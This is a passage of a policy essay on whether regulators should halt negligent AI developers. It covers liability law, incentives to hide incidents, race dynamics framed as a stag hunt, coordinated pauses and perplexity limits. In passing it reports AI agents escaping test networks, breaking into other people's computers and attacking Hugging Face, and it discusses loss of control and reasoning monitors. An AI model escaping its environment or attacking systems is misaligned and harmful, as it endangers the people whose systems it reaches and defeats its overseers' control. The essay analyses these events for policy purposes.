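The prospect of paying damages should also make companies careful, but it is a much weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds everything a company owns. Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical developer worth $5 billion that might cause $200 billion of damage. Basic safeguards cost $10 million and reduce the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. Advanced safeguards cost $50 million and reduce it to 0.5%, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and reduce it to 0.1%.

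The public would be best off with the comprehensive safeguards, which cost $190 million more than the basic ones and prevent a further $1.8 billion of expected harm (0.9% of $200 billion). But the company cannot lose more than $5 billion. Even if it has to pay for any disaster, choosing the comprehensive safeguards over the basic ones reduces its expected payout by only $45 million (0.9% of $5 billion). That is less than the extra $190 million they cost, so the company will choose the basic ones.

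Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence law gives better incentives here than strict liability, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing. In his example, though, the improvement is limited. A company with basic safeguards expects to lose $60 million, which combines the safeguards' $10 million cost with a 1% chance of losing $5 billion. It would spend $50 million on advanced safeguards if they were sure to satisfy a court. But if the court would accept only comprehensive safeguards, the company would do better to keep the basic ones and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem is still severe under negligence law.

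A company that has already done more damage than it can pay for may become more reckless, because until the court rules it has little left to lose and one hugely profitable model might save it. Ramakrishnan calls this "gambling for resurrection". A bigger claim for damages makes the gamble more tempting, while a halt prevents it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the strict-liability bill described earlier, a single failure of a frontier model could do more harm than any victim or insurer can absorb. If so, victims might not receive the compensation the bill promises. The bill would still encourage developers to make their models safer before release, as the institute hopes, but a company would have little reason to care about damage beyond what it could pay for.

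One might object that most of the harm AI has done so far was reversible and small enough to compensate, and that courts can handle even cases involving a death. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary, describes what led to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case that ended in a settlement. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot and died by suicide. No payment can undo such a loss, but courts have dealt with deaths for centuries without closing down the industries responsible. Car makers, for example, stay in business although people die in their cars every day.

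The objection is right about most AI products, so it is wrong to claim that damages are inadequate for AI in general. But the record comes from models less capable than those developers are building now, so it is weak evidence about the worst harm a new model could do. The argument from irreversible harm should therefore apply only where there is evidence that a model could kill many people or that nobody could recall it. It would justify stopping the upload of a model that might help a novice make a virus, but not stopping a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

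The AI Frontiers commentary adds that judges may lack the technical knowledge to manage AI risks, and that relying heavily on lawsuits may be premature while norms are still forming. These are good reasons to doubt lawsuits, but they give little support for halts, because an official who can't tell whether a developer was careful will also struggle to decide whether to stop it.

### What one fault suggests about the others

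Carelessness in one part of a project is evidence of undiscovered faults in other parts. An example with invented numbers shows how strong this evidence can be.

Suppose 100 developers are each about to release a model, and 20 of them are careless. A careless developer's model has a 60% chance of containing a serious hidden fault, and a careful developer's has a 10% chance. On average, 12 of the careless developers' models and eight of the careful developers' models will contain such a fault. If we know nothing else about a developer, its model therefore has a 20% chance of containing one.

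An inspector now discovers that one developer skipped a standard safety test. Suppose that half of the careless developers skip this test, but only one in 20 of the careful ones. Then ten careless developers and four careful ones skipped it. On average, 6.4 of their 14 models have a hidden fault, six from the careless developers and 0.4 from the careful ones. So the chance that this developer's model has a hidden fault has risen from 20% to about 46%. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

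Fining the developer for the missed test would leave the chance at 46%. Making the developer run the test would help with the problems it can detect. A pause would give somebody time to look for other problems.

In real investigations, the first known failure often turns out to be one of several. Investigators of the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg found a disabled braking system, unsupervised operators and a division without a safety department. In July 2026, OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found in its package service, and agents escaped through another the next day.

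The inference depends on the faults having a common cause. If the developer skipped the test because its managers cut every test short, other faults are likely. If one engineer misread a calendar, the missed test is much weaker evidence about the rest of the project. The inspector should therefore find out why the developer skipped the test before recommending a long halt.

How the fault came to light also matters. Suppose no inspector visits, and the public learns of a skipped test only if the developer admits it. All four careful developers that skipped the test admit it, but only one of the ten careless ones that did so admits it. One in five of those that admit it is therefore careless, the same proportion as among all 100 developers, so an admission is no evidence that a developer is careless. If careless developers confessed even less often, an admission would be evidence of care.

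Of the 95 developers that admit nothing, 19 are careless. That is 20%, the same rate as among the developers that confess. A regulator that halts only those that confess would leave most of the careless developers alone.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often careless AI companies report their own mistakes. Even so, a reviewer should count a fault that outsiders found more heavily against a company than one the company looked for and published promptly. A fault that the company knew about for weeks and left in place should count most, even if it eventually published the details, because the delay is itself careless.

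### Time as a penalty

A fine may not deter a company that has plenty of money and is in a hurry. According to AI Frontiers, the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. OpenAI spends that much about every 20 days searching its records for incidents. By contrast, a two-month halt could take away most of a leading developer's lead over its competitors, and the developer cannot recover the lost time by spending money.

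If the only aim is to punish, though, a halt is wasteful. A large enough fine would hurt the company just as much, and the public would get the money while customers kept the product. The threat of a halt is therefore most useful where the law limits fines to amounts that companies can treat as an ordinary expense. Lawsuits may also deter companies more than the sums involved suggest. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of several studies which found that litigation deters companies more through the risk to their reputation than through the money they could lose.

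The most serious objection is that companies would hide incidents to avoid being stopped. Suppose a halt would cost a company $100 million, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering an incident it hides. If discovery leads only to the same halt, hiding the incident has an expected cost of $20 million, compared with $100 million for reporting it. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the extra penalty for concealment is more than $400 million. If outside evaluators or protected whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the extra penalty would only have to exceed $100 million.

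Companies can also avoid creating evidence. They can test less, and Ramakrishnan notes that a developer might also have a perverse incentive to post a model's weights online, although this is a riskier form of release. The developer would then have no logs of the model's use, so victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove which model the attacker used, and harder to sue the developer.

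These incentives are a good reason not to punish honest reports with halts, but they can be reduced. In American aviation, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. An AI regulator could similarly waive penalties for a developer that reports promptly. The regulator could not promise to let a dangerous test continue, just as an airline that reports a cracked wing cannot keep flying the aircraft, but it could end the halt as soon as the danger had passed. A developer that concealed an incident would face a longer inspection and a penalty.

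Ramakrishnan suggests further rules for legislatures to consider. If a developer harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, it would owe more than the victim's losses. After certain catastrophes, directors who had not hired competent independent investigators would be personally liable. Personal liability might work where a corporate fine doesn't, since directors who already consider the company's money lost will still care about their own. But these rules would apply only after somebody had discovered the harm and won a lawsuit.

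### Risks that nobody agreed to

If an AI agent could disable a hospital's computers, the people who depend on that hospital face a risk they never agreed to, from a model they may never have used. A patient who agrees to a risky operation at least hopes to benefit from it. People who had no such choice can reasonably ask the developer to show that the work is safe before it begins, rather than having to prove afterwards that it was dangerous.

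Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, would require this proof from any company whose failure might kill everyone. He wants such companies to present safety cases (reasoned arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. They could not legally proceed until a neutral third party had certified that the project met clear standards. He notes that this is vastly more than AI companies have to do now.

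*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues on legal grounds that when damage may be irreversible, the party causing the danger should have to prove that its activity is safe, because that party often holds most of the information about the danger. The paper takes this reasoning from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a case that New Zealand brought over French nuclear tests, so the argument is respectable but not binding. The paper also cites a trade dispute about hormones in beef, in which an appeals body held that the precautionary principle does not by itself excuse judges from applying the ordinary rules for interpreting a treaty. A government that wants to reverse the burden of proof should therefore write that into its laws.

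One objection is that no new technology could meet an unlimited burden of proof. Nobody could have shown in 1903 that an aeroplane would never crash into a house. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argue that restricting an activity because of anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than restricting it after harm has happened. They consider a restriction even harder to justify if a less restrictive measure, such as making society more resilient, would address the risk. In the hospital example, resilience would mean repairing the hospital's computers and keeping backups.

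The burden of proof can be limited, however. Aviation regulators require evidence that an aircraft meets particular standards, not proof that it will never crash, and airlines can operate under those rules. Similarly, before testing an AI's hacking ability, a developer could have to show that the test network has no route to the internet and that someone will notice if the AI escapes. Resilience is also worth funding, but it is not enough when one attack reaches thousands of hospitals before they can repair their systems.

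A company that skipped a test has a particularly weak complaint about the burden of proof, because it could have collected the evidence and chose not to. Ramakrishnan considers a stronger version of his malfunction doctrine, under which the developer would have to prove in court that it had been careful. Extending the idea to a halt seems fair, because if a developer's own neglect is the reason nobody knows whether its project is safe, the developer should be the one to wait while somebody finds out.

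Consent is still not a complete answer, because a halt also affects people who did not agree to it, such as patients with incurable diseases that the delayed research might cure.

### The case for carrying on

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the fullest recent account of the harm that delay might do. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Going without it is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing.

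His simplest model assumes that the average person now has 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years.

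Nobody faces exactly that choice, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. Bostrom also considers how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. He finds that launching at once is usually best if the initial risk is low, but waiting some years is often better if it is high. Very slow safety research favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and so does very fast research because a short wait is enough. The best plan becomes somewhat more cautious when he accounts for how few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

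A pause can be worthwhile even on Bostrom's simplest assumptions. If people have 40 years left on average, about one in 40 dies during each year of waiting. With a 20% risk of catastrophe today, a year's delay would lengthen the average life if it cut the risk to below about 18%. A six-week delay would need to cut the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

The number of people who die each day is also a poor measure of the harm done by halting one company. About seven million people would die during a six-week delay like Anthropic's, but very few of them would have lived if the company had started training on time, because its existing models stay in use, other researchers continue to work, and new medicines need long trials. Bostrom's argument is much stronger against a worldwide ban lasting decades.

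His analysis covers only people alive today and leaves out future generations, to whom extinction might matter most. He says it does not imply any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58 and among the people the analysis covers, worries that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he is 65.

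Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends faster development because he expects it to bring better medicine and much greater prosperity to billions of living people. He argues that nobody can reliably predict the long-term effects of speeding up or slowing down AI, and that governments should therefore be very reluctant to impose large, definite losses on people today for speculative gains in the distant future.

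This objection has little force against a halt for negligence, which concerns harm that a competent developer could have expected. An agent's escape from a poorly secured test network, for example, is easier to predict than a cure for ageing. The objection is reasonable against halting AI over what might happen in a thousand years.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much customers would lose from delay. Gan, an economist, models a developer that divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and researching safety. The example uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during 18 months of development at full speed. A regulator limits the danger in any month and allows development to finish at most a year late. By the end, safety research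 must have halved the danger nearly six times. If each halving takes almost three months, the developer needs at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as that, no plan can meet both the danger limit and the deadline.

Gan's main plan puts all the computing power into safety research first, then follows the original schedule. This is possible because computing power keeps growing. In the example, it doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late can match the original pace of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work, one version leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services, though they get nothing for the first two years. If the research is as productive as the example assumes,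 7.5 months of safety work at the start would be enough, and customers would lose about 4%.

Gan emphasises that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts. But the reasoning shows why the work done during a halt matters. A pause prevents the dangers of training a stronger model, but models already in use remain dangerous. If the company's safety researchers spend the pause waiting for the lawyers, customers lose the benefits of progress and gain very little protection.

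Another argument for carrying on is that developers learn about safety by building and testing real systems. Bostrom expects progress on safety to be unusually fast just after a very advanced system first exists, because researchers can then examine it instead of guessing from weaker ones. For many of his scenarios, he therefore recommends building it quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, applies similar reasoning to the attack on Hugging Face. It accepts that developers should take loss of control seriously, but wants them to use the incident to design better test environments instead of treating it as a reason to pause development. It also wants defenders to have the best models to stay ahead of attackers.

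Without tests like ExploitGym, outsiders would know less about what agents can do, and the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 took a useful tool from people who repair software. But learning by building is a better argument for letting careful developers continue than careless ones, because a developer learns from its tests only if somebody acts on the results. OpenAI's staff let the test run for another week after the alert of 27 June.

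The effects of general-purpose systems are also hard to foresee, since no developer can list everything that customers will do with them. If developers had to foresee every use first, they would never release anything. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments should set conservative limits instead of finding out too late, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities.

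In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure about the future too, but they would respond by reducing the uncertainty and building resilience. They argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology. Unpredictability alone cannot settle whether to take such measures, but it does favour testing a model with a few users and limited access before giving it to millions, since a surprise will then do less damage.

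A halt can also backfire. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and appears pointless, people may refuse to pause later when they need to. Computers and methods might keep improving during a pause, making progress afterwards more sudden and harder to control. A temporary halt might also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Carlsmith, who favours much more restraint than Bostrom, shares several of these worries, but still thinks it is important to build the ability to stop if the evidence becomes bad enough. This seems sensible, because being able to stop does not oblige anyone to do so.

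### Would the same arguments stop a careful developer?

Two of the arguments for stopping a developer depend on its having been negligent. One is that its carelessness gives particular reason to suspect hidden faults, and the other is that stopping it would deter further carelessness. Both would lose most of their force if the company replaced its managers, fixed its procedures and let outsiders check the results.

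The arguments from irreversible harm and consent do not depend on negligence. An epidemic is just as deadly if the developer was careful, and strangers still haven't agreed to the risk. Negligence can strengthen these arguments by making a disaster more likely and leaving less evidence that the project is safe. But anyone who relies on them should be prepared to stop some careful developers too.

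Delay has drawbacks whether the developer is careful or careless. A cure is equally valuable to a patient whichever company develops it, although a careless company is less likely to notice if the treatment is dangerous.

The boundary is less clear if a developer takes every available precaution and a serious danger remains. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law examines how a company carries out an activity and cannot condemn its decision to undertake the activity at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. The cricket club won because balls so rarely left the ground, but Lord Reid said that if cricket could not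 be played somewhere without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

Ramakrishnan argues that a developer with excellent safeguards can still be negligent if it goes ahead when the remaining risk is unreasonably large. In the court cases he researched, AI developers all said that they had taken reasonable precautions. None argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, a defence that would invite the question of why the company had released the model at all.

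## Does stopping one project help if its rivals carry on?

A developer can defend building a dangerous model by saying that somebody else would have built one anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. Other developers will probably say the same to anyone who wants to halt their projects.

### The argument from competition

Suppose two companies, one careful and one careless, are equally likely to be the first to build an extremely powerful model. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company gets there first and 20% if the careless one does. While both are racing, the overall chance is 15%. If the careful company drops out, the careless one is sure to be first and the chance rises to 20%, so the careful company has made everyone less safe by stopping.

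The result changes if the careful company has a lead. A company six months ahead that stops for six weeks will still be first, and it will have had six more weeks to make its model safe. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a leader could stay ahead through a pause of a few weeks, but seldom through one of half a year.

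The argument also assumes that the company thinking of stopping is more careful than its rivals. Managers tend to think well of their own precautions, so every company in the race may sincerely believe that it is the one that must not stop, though they can't all be right. The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, and agents from both companies broke into other people's computers in 2026. The difference between the two is so small that neither has much reason to think the world needs it to stay ahead.

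Finally, the argument assumes that the careless company will behave the same way whatever the careful one does. But the careless company may be hurrying mainly because the careful one is close behind. If it responded to the careful company's withdrawal by testing for longer, and so cut its own risk from 20% to 14%, the withdrawal would lower the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to 14%.

All this concerns a race in which the danger depends on who wins, but many of the harms that negligence causes don't depend on that. What rivals are doing matters little when a halt prevents an accident that only one company was about to cause. If OpenAI had stopped its hacking test on 27 June, no other company's agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead.

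### When the careless company is the one that stops

In the example, stopping the careless company lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 10%. Competition is then a reason to stop it, because a more careful rival takes the lead.

A careless company might argue that a worse one would take its place, which can be checked. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judged in September that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up. Stopping OpenAI then would have put Anthropic in front, and the index rates Anthropic slightly higher. A halt that put xAI or DeepSeek in front would have been harder to defend, since both got an F.

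A halt can also reduce the competitive pressure to skip tests. If a regulator stops a company for two months because it skipped two months of tests, the company gains no time by skipping them, and a competitor that ran the tests has less reason to skip them next time than if the regulator had done nothing.

If every company is equally careless, stopping one of them won't improve the race. It may still prevent a particular accident, but a regulator that wanted to reduce the wider danger would have to restrain them all.

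### What rivals did during the pauses of 2026

The pauses of 2026 offer a little evidence about how competitors respond. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the escape that preceded OpenAI's widest pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

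These launches show that nobody waited during a rival's pause, but not that anyone sped up to exploit it, because companies plan releases well in advance. The companies that paused also kept releasing models. According to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, they said they meant to slow their work, not stop it.

Amodei hopes to influence competitors by example, a strategy he calls a race to the top. In a passage thezvi quotes, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He claims those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. Thezvi likes the method but points out that Anthropic could use it from second place, and that racing for the lead encourages everyone else to race.

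Something like this happened in September. Alberto reports that after Amodei called for a slower pace, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and that OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let in independent evaluators. But a company can let in evaluators without giving up its lead, and no rival appears to have followed Anthropic's six-week delay with one of its own.

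Influence is also easy to overestimate when everyone is reacting to the same events. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns on 6 September, six days before Amodei's essay. The attack on Hugging Face had given both men a reason to worry.

### Carlsmith's game

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which two arrested partners each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore confess, although both would be better off if neither did. If AI developers were in this position, each would race even if it knew the others would hold back.

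Carlsmith thinks this may make the problem look harder than it is. He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. One country thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If both go slowly, the eventual chance is only 10%.

| | Your rival holds back | Your rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 10% chance of extinction; neither side dominates | 60% chance of extinction; otherwise your rival leads |
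| **You rush** | 50% chance of extinction; otherwise you lead | 50% or 60%, depending on who is first |

If your rival is going to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too, because if you are first, the risk of extinction is lower and, if people survive, you get a world you prefer. But if your rival is going to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and leading the world may not be worth that.

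Whether holding back is your better choice depends on how much you dislike the idea of your rival in charge. Suppose you score extinction at 0, a world you lead at 100, a world your rival leads at 40, and a world neither of you dominates at 70. If your rival holds back, holding back too is worth 63 to you (a 90% chance of survival times 70) and rushing is worth 50 (a 50% chance times 100), so you hold back. If your rival rushes, holding back is worth only 16 (a 40% chance times 40) and joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth 33 (the average of 50 and 16), so you rush.

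Either outcome is therefore stable, since nobody wants to change course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but a hunter who expects the other to wander off does better to chase a hare. The main difficulty is trust. Carlsmith observes that if a country announces that its opponents will obviously race, and races for that reason, it may cause them to race.

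The result depends on the scores. If you score a world your rival leads at 0, the score for the shared world falls to 50 and the score for holding back together falls to 45, which is less than the 50 from rushing alone. You would then rush whatever your rival did, even though you would prefer the 45 from holding back together to the 25 you can expect from a race, which makes this a true prisoner's dilemma. With Carlsmith's percentages, and the shared world always scored halfway between your world and your rival's, the dilemma arises whenever you score your rival's world below about 11.

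The situation can also be better than a stag hunt. Carlsmith notes that a second project may add danger, because one side's precautions can fail when the other's hold. If the two risks were completely independent and both sides finished, the chance of surviving a race would be 20% (50% of 40%). Joining the race would then be worth 14 and staying out 16, so you would hold back even if your rival rushed.

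A government that thinks the risk is low enough may have no reason to cooperate in this game. If it put the risk of extinction at 1% in every case, it would score rushing alone at 99 and holding back together at about 69. It would rush whatever its rivals did, and it would not want an agreement because it would expect only delay from one. Some people at AI companies hold similar views. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, has written that the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity are tiny and that he feels good about speeding up its development. But he would support a ban on dangerous superintelligence, so evidence of danger might change what he wants.

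Carlsmith's example is about countries, and companies in the same country are probably easier to restrain. An American may strongly prefer that the United States rather than China lead in AI, but care little whether the leader is OpenAI or Anthropic. If the two outcomes are valued nearly equally, the choice depends almost entirely on the risk. A company that accepted that it was the 60% builder would have no good public reason to race the 50% builder, even if the other company refused to slow down. Its shareholders would still have a private reason to race, so the decision should not be left to them.

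### Spending a lead and dropping out

A developer can slow down by itself in two ways. Carlsmith calls one of them "burning a lead", which means using a lead over rivals to work on safety without falling behind. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos between February and June. The company has only as much time as its lead, though. If several companies race for a lead that they all intend to use for safety work, none may get far enough ahead to have much time for it.

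The other way is to drop out of the race and accept falling behind. A company might do this because it refuses to cause a catastrophe itself, even if somebody else will. It might also hope to reduce the pressure on others to race, or want to follow the policy it would like everyone to adopt. It can keep publishing safety research, and will have more people and computers for it. But the companies still racing remain as dangerous as before, unless they use that research.

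A conditional promise avoids some of these problems. In a stag hunt, each side needs to hear "we will stop if you do." According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic made such a pledge in June 2026, on the condition that every rival did the same. The blog argued that the pledge would never have to be kept, because one rival will always refuse. That criticism is fair, since requiring every company to agree gives a veto to whichever one worries least. A promise that depended only on the two or three closest competitors would be much more likely to take effect.

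### Proposals for stopping together

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is an early proposal for joint restraint. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it and any similar models. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause their own similar models. During the pause, the first developer would isolate the failed model, protect it from theft, find out why it had failed and try to make it safer. Developers would resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds.

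During the pause, developers would also restrict similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research, so that nobody else could quickly build the same thing. This would require them not to post the weights of frontier models online.

Under the scheme, unlike in a lone pause, a company that finds a danger in its own model doesn't fall behind by admitting it, because its competitors stop too. This should make it easier for companies to be honest. But a company that is losing the race might welcome a pause, so somebody independent would need to confirm the test result.

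Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan. Companies could act voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement. They could all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any model failed its tests, or the law could require them to. An agreement may conflict with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products, and Alaga and Schuett suggest that working through a third party might partly avoid this. They leave open what counts as failing and which models count as similar. Those questions would have been crucial in July 2026. Claude and OpenAI's prototype came from different companies but could both hack, and each company could have argued that its own model was different enough to carry on.

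That month, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Even so, the letter is evidence that many people inside the companies don't regard the race as inevitable.

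AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which quotes the letter, tentatively suggests ways the government could do what the employees wanted. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies may use their computers only to serve customers. The next is a quota, which might require a company to use at least 70% of its computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

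A company could label ordinary research as safety research, so the group would make it publish the results and most of the code. Any company that cheated would be paying for improvements that its competitors could use for free. This is clever, but it might also discourage good safety research that depends on a company's secret methods. The group would start with a quota of about 5% and raise it if the rule worked.

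In November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can understand and monitor their models better. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that Altman supports the idea. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI published log perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7, equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and the recent model had one of about 2.1.

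OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Exame explains that this range is a forecast, not the limit Pachocki wants. He wants the industry to choose a limit and a milestone to reach before anyone exceeds that limit. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

A shared number would make it harder for a company to claim that its model was safely below the limit. But perplexity is a poor measure on its own, as Pachocki largely accepts. Developers test on different text, and OpenAI's figures come from its own private code. A model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer, without its perplexity falling. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its model much better at hacking. For this reason, Pachocki would add other measurements.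 When he published the proposal, no other developer had agreed to it.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed legislation that would let the government block a model's release after independent tests for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. By 30 November, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he also wanted the government to be able to block training and internal deployment, through a defined administrative process. This is a large change because the escapes of 2026 happened during those stages.

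The best-known part of the plan is a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a company may use a new frontier model to build its successor. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. By the same calculation as for Anthropic's 14-day trial, a company would lose roughly 24 to 36 days of progress with each model, and probably less, since it could still use older models. The AI Futures Project's version is much stricter and would allow AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

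Some politicians think a slower race is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. A ban would end the race between American companies but would not bind anyone abroad.

### Could anyone check?

A company that pauses needs to know that its competitors have paused too. This seems manageable within one country, where auditors could work inside each company, employees could report violations, and the government could impose heavy penalties. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic, because governments already forbid some kinds of biological and chemical research, and those bans are a strong though imperfect deterrent.

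Checking another country is harder. Inspectors could track most computing power, because large data centres are difficult to hide and a few companies make the most advanced chips, but they could not track ideas. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate is uncertain, and if halving took 14 months, the top of their range, the project with a tenth would need almost four years.

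Researchers would probably make slower progress during a pause because they would have fewer computers for experiments, though AI might speed up their work. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably enforce a pause for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but he doubts they could do so for decades. To be confident that nobody was working on better methods, they would need surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

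Requiring international approval to resume also makes it harder to protect secrets. An American company can show its secrets to an American regulator that is not in the race, but an international body would employ people from rival countries, and each government would expect its secrets to leak. Carlsmith has no complete answer to this problem, which may be a bigger obstacle to a lasting agreement than cheating.

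### China

The most common objection to slowing American companies is that China would overtake them. Amodei opposes a general halt partly for this reason, but he thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he wants tighter controls on chips to protect that lead.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American work stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods and would have less to copy. The United States could also resume work if China came close. American companies cannot yet keep out the best government hackers, so racing ahead may simply give China a better model to steal. Spending six weeks on security might well protect the lead better than spending them on training.

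These estimates come from people who favour a slowdown, and the plan to speed up again depends on noticing in time that China is close. A long unilateral halt would be risky. But a developer cannot use competition with China to excuse a badly secured test or a skipped evaluation, since fixing those takes days or weeks. Carlsmith criticises some advocates of restraint for dismissing the risk of permanent authoritarian rule, and he is right that anyone proposing a halt of several years would have to take that risk seriously.

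Neither the US nor the Chinese government showed much interest in a slowdown in September. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected one, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. In a stag hunt, each side cooperates only if it expects the other to, so statements like these do harm even if neither side fully means them.

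Thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every country joined. If so, China is his real objection, and an agreement would answer it. If not, his case rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies can build it safely, and he should defend it on those grounds.

### Progress stored up and released at once

Sanders opposes a pause partly because computing power would accumulate and developers would use it all when the pause ended. The resulting jump in capability might be more dangerous than steady progress.

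The size of the jump depends mainly on the length of the pause. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's example, it grows by only about 17% in six weeks but sixteenfold in two years. If researchers also halved the computing power needed for the same result every eight months, the developer's computing power would go eight times further after two years, for a combined increase of 128 times. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long ban that might suddenly collapse than against the pauses companies have tried.

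Developers could gradually release the progress stored up during a pause. Carlsmith prefers rules that apply at each new level of capability to a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. The AI Futures Project worries more about an international agreement that breaks down, leaving each country with a mass of idle chips. In earlier work, it proposed arrangements that would let the countries destroy each other's computing power if that happened. This might deter cheating, but it is drastic and could itself start a conflict.

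### Rules that favour the leaders

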